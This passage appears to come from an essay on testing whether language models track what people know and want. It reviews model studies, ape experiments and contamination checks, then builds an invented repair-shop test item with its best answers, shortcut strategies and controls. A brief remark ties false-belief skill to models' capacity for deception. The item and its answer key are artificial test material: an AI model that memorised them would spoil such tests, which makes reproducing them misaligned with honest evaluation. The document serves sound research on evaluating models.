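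The easier true-belief tasks show why a test needs both kinds. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, passed 88% of them but only one of the 440 others. A model can often create a true belief by putting the people and objects mentioned in the goal together, without considering what anyone has missed. Slater and colleagues find it mildly reassuring that models are worse at creating false beliefs, because deception depends on them, but the difference for GPT-5 was only 8 points.

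In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models and ten people with a two-team game. Players see objects go into containers, and some players leave the room before the contents change. The model then learns which player will have to say what is in a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell someone what is in a container or ask someone, losing half a point either way, or it can pass with no penalty. The model should tell a teammate who missed a change, but telling one who already has the right answer loses half a point for no benefit. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that always choosing the same action scores 50%.

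Without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the best recent models matched people at judging what a teammate knew. No model answering without reasoning was clearly above chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date because it had left the room. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

The models' failure to act on what they do and don't know may partly be a sensible gamble. Asking a reliable teammate guarantees 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing earns 1 point if the object is still where the model last saw it, so passing is better whenever the model puts the chance of that above 50%. Ackerman counts passing as an error here and says that the point values were arbitrary. But when Ackerman asked six of the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, they were right only 61.5% of the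 time, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the failure.

Ackerman's control experiments narrow down the causes of the other failures. For models that answered without reasoning, adding changes of belief to the story lowered accuracy, while adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect, so the story's length was not the main problem. When a list of who knew what replaced the story, the accuracy of seven capable models at telling true beliefs from false ones rose from 64% to 97%, so they evidently understood the rules and the payoffs. The list didn't simply give the answer away, because six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement with it.

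### Behaviour rules and mind reading

Experiments with apes partly inspired Ackerman's game. Their designers had to deal with the same problem, because an ape can't explain its answer and whatever it does could be a learnt response to something visible.

In 2004 Josep Call, Brian Hare and colleagues compared how chimpanzees reacted to people who were unwilling to give them food and people who were unable to. Sometimes the experimenter held out food and teasingly pulled it back, and sometimes the experimenter tried to hand it over but dropped it. The chimpanzee got nothing either way, so it could not infer the experimenter's intent from the outcome. Yet the chimpanzees left sooner and produced more behaviours, such as banging on the cage, when the experimenter was unwilling.

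Teasing and fumbling look different, though, and a chimpanzee might react to the movements without considering what the person wants. A 2009 study of capuchin monkeys by Webb Phillips and colleagues controlled for this. The monkeys also left sooner when a person seemed unwilling, but not when rods made the same movements as the person's hands, so the movements alone didn't produce the effect. The monkeys could still have learnt from experience which movements of a human hand usually come before food.

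Hare and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food, and found that the subordinate preferred food that the dominant couldn't see, or hadn't seen anyone hide. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that the subordinate might simply avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing. This is a behaviour rule, which links one visible fact to another without any idea of seeing or knowing. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle whether chimpanzees understand seeing, because a chimpanzee can only judge what another has seen from visible facts, such as where it was and which way it faced, and a behaviour rule could use those same facts directly.

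In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a test for animals that was designed to rule out surface cues. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours and finds that it can see through only one. It then meets people wearing the goggles. Because it has never watched anyone wearing either pair, it cannot have learned a rule about how the wearers act. If it begs only from the person who can see, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used a similar idea in 2019, with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Only the apes that had found it was also opaque up close looked where a person behind it would mistakenly search for an object that had been moved.

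Language models have been trained on many descriptions of what people in blindfolds and locked rooms know, so a model could pass a test about these situations by applying a learnt rule. An experimenter can instead invent a fact, state it once in the prompt, and see whether the model works out what it implies about what someone knows or wants. A sceptic can still propose a rule that covers the new case, but each added case makes the rule longer, and a rule that gives the right answer whenever someone learns, misses or misunderstands something is hardly different from an account of what people know.

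### Has the model seen the test before?

New situations also protect against contamination, provided they are really new. Yin and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing scores on older and newer source datasets. They reasoned that a model that had memorised the older ones would score close to 100% on them, and found that most scores were below 60%. This rules out wholesale memorisation, but partial familiarity could still add a few points. The open-weight models tended to score lower on newer datasets, which could be a sign of contamination, or the newer datasets may be harder.

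Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, for 12 distinctive phrases from the game. Six didn't appear. To check that the search worked, Ackerman also looked for common phrases, and found "leaves the room" 192,211 times in the largest collection. A search like this can't find the same story told in different words, and outsiders can't search the text that commercial models learnt from. Writing questions shortly before the test and keeping them private is safer, though testing a commercial model on them exposes them to its developer.

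### One item and its controls

The following invented item combines these precautions. The model is helping Mara in a repair shop and reads:

> Mara stocked both cupboards yesterday and now needs one item for a repair. The near cupboard holds tape and string. The far cupboard holds tape and glue. A notice in the hall says that the near cupboard is open today, and Mara came in through the hall. She walks past the near cupboard to the far one, finds its door jammed and comes back with nothing.

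The model has tape, string and glue in a bag. It can hand Mara one of them or ask what she needs. As with the two Annas, the right choice is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and asking first 0.8. Mara returns with nothing in every version, so the outcome gives no clue to what she wanted. Each version differs from another by one word:

| Version | Change | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Hand over glue |
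| 2 | The near cupboard holds *glue* and string | Hand over tape |
| 3 | The near cupboard is *locked* | Ask |
| 4 | As version 3, but Mara came in through the *yard* | Hand over glue |

Suppose all three items are equally likely before Mara moves. Suppose also that in version 1, someone who wants glue goes to the far cupboard 95% of the time, someone who wants tape goes there 5% of the time, and someone who wants string never does. Bayes' rule gives glue a probability of 0.95, so handing it over is worth 0.9 on average, more than asking. In version 3, Mara knows that the near cupboard is locked, so someone who wants tape would also go to the far one. Tape and glue are then equally likely, and handing over either is worth 0 on average, so the model should ask. In version 4, she hasn't seen the notice and would have tried the near cupboard for tape, so the answer is glue again.

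Several shortcuts do well on some versions, but none of these gets all four right:

| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hand over glue | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Hand over the item in both cupboards | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hand over what only the far cupboard holds | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The same, but ask if a cupboard is locked | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
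| Always ask | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Infer what Mara wants from what she knows | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The item counts as solved only if the model gets all four versions right. Someone choosing at random among the four actions would manage this once in 256 attempts. Other explanations need controls of their own:

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Change the order of the cupboards and of the possible actions | The model prefers whatever comes first |
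| Replace tape, string and glue with invented names | The model associates certain objects with repairs |
| Reword each version in ten ways and compute the phrasing share | The model depends on one particular wording |
| Replace the notice with a blue cone, and say that staff know it means "near cupboard locked" | The model has learnt how people react to notices about locked doors |
| Have an empty trolley roll past the near cupboard instead of Mara, so that asking is best | The model picks an item from the path, whether or not anyone chose it |
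| Add events that don't affect the cupboards or what Mara knows | The model fails because the story is long |
| Ask what each cupboard holds and whether Mara knows that the near one is locked | The model has lost track of the scene |
| State that Mara needs glue | The model doesn't understand the actions or their payoffs |
| Write new stories on the same plan and keep them private | The model remembers the item |

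At least five people should judge every version of an item before any model is tested on it. If they disagree about the best action, the experimenter should drop the item. Choosing items because models fail them would repeat the problem with IntentGrasp's hard set. A separate group of people should then take the test to provide the human score, with the same text, payoffs and number of attempts as the models.

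The controls also help explain why a model fails. A model that hands over tape in version 4 and says Mara knew about the lock has misjudged what she knew. If a model correctly says she didn't know, but still asks her what she needs, it has the relevant fact and isn't using it.
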